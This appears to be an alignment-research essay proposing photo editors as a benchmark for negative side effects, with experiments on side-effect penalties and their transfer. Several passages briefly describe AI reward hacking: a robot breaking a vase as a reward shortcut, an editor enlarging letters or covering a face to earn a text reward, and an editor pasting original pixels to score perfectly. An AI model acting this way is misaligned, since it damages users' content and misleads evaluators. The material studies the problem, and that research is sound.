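Alignment researchers have struggled to find good tests for side effects. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) notes that it is hard to define a measure that works in many settings, and that earlier work had mostly used simple gridworlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) offered a more complex world as a benchmark, but its green cells matter only because the designers decided they should. Photographs, by contrast, contain things that people already care about, and AI editors that damage those things are in everyday use. A test is also easy to repeat because the source image can be reused.

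Researchers could test whether an image editor can learn a general sense of what to leave alone. Amodei and colleagues suggested training a penalty for side effects on many tasks and transferring it to new ones, because a cleaning robot and a painting robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Researchers could use such a penalty to train an editor to preserve text and faces while removing objects, then test whether it preserves the number of people in a crowd when adding people elsewhere. If it protected only the attributes it was trained on, that would be evidence that it had learned nothing more general from the penalty.

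Another experiment could vary how strongly the editor is penalised for changes and record how often it completes the request, misses changes the request entails, and makes unrequested changes. As the penalty increases, a good method would reduce unrequested changes well before it started leaving behind the shadows of removed objects or failing to make the requested edits. The professional rules could supply different sets of weights for the penalty, so researchers could test whether one editor can adapt to a newspaper, a laboratory and a family album.

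Good results from an image editor might only reflect greater skill, which is not evidence of how an agent behaves when damage increases its reward. The robot breaks the vase because doing so is a shortcut to its reward. A garbled label doesn't help an editor add a badge, so it is more likely to be a failure of skill or attention. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) makes a similar distinction. A system with a good objective can still cause harm because it lacks information about its surroundings, as when a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and spread them around the house.

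Training an editor with a badly chosen reward could make the two problems more alike. For instance, a reward based only on spelling can produce oversized letters, because damaging the layout in this way helps the editor earn the reward. A test bed for alignment could create such incentives on purpose, for example by rewarding legible text and checking whether the editor covers a face to make room for it.

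Even this test would involve only one picture at a time. An agent that drops a vase from a tall building causes damage later, and one that sends an email can't take it back. Other people also act in the agent's world, sometimes in response to the agent. An image editor returns its picture and stops, so a test of editing can't show whether a system would close the door behind it, leave the sushi for the customer or allow someone to switch it off.

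Researchers would also have to rule out solutions that rely on properties specific to images. An editor that pastes the original pixels back outside a mask could score perfectly there without any ability to judge what matters. Permissions are a partial equivalent for agents, since they can stop a program from touching files outside one folder. But the user in Qu and colleagues' example wanted some files in the folder deleted and others kept, and the agent could not have told them apart from the folder's boundary alone.
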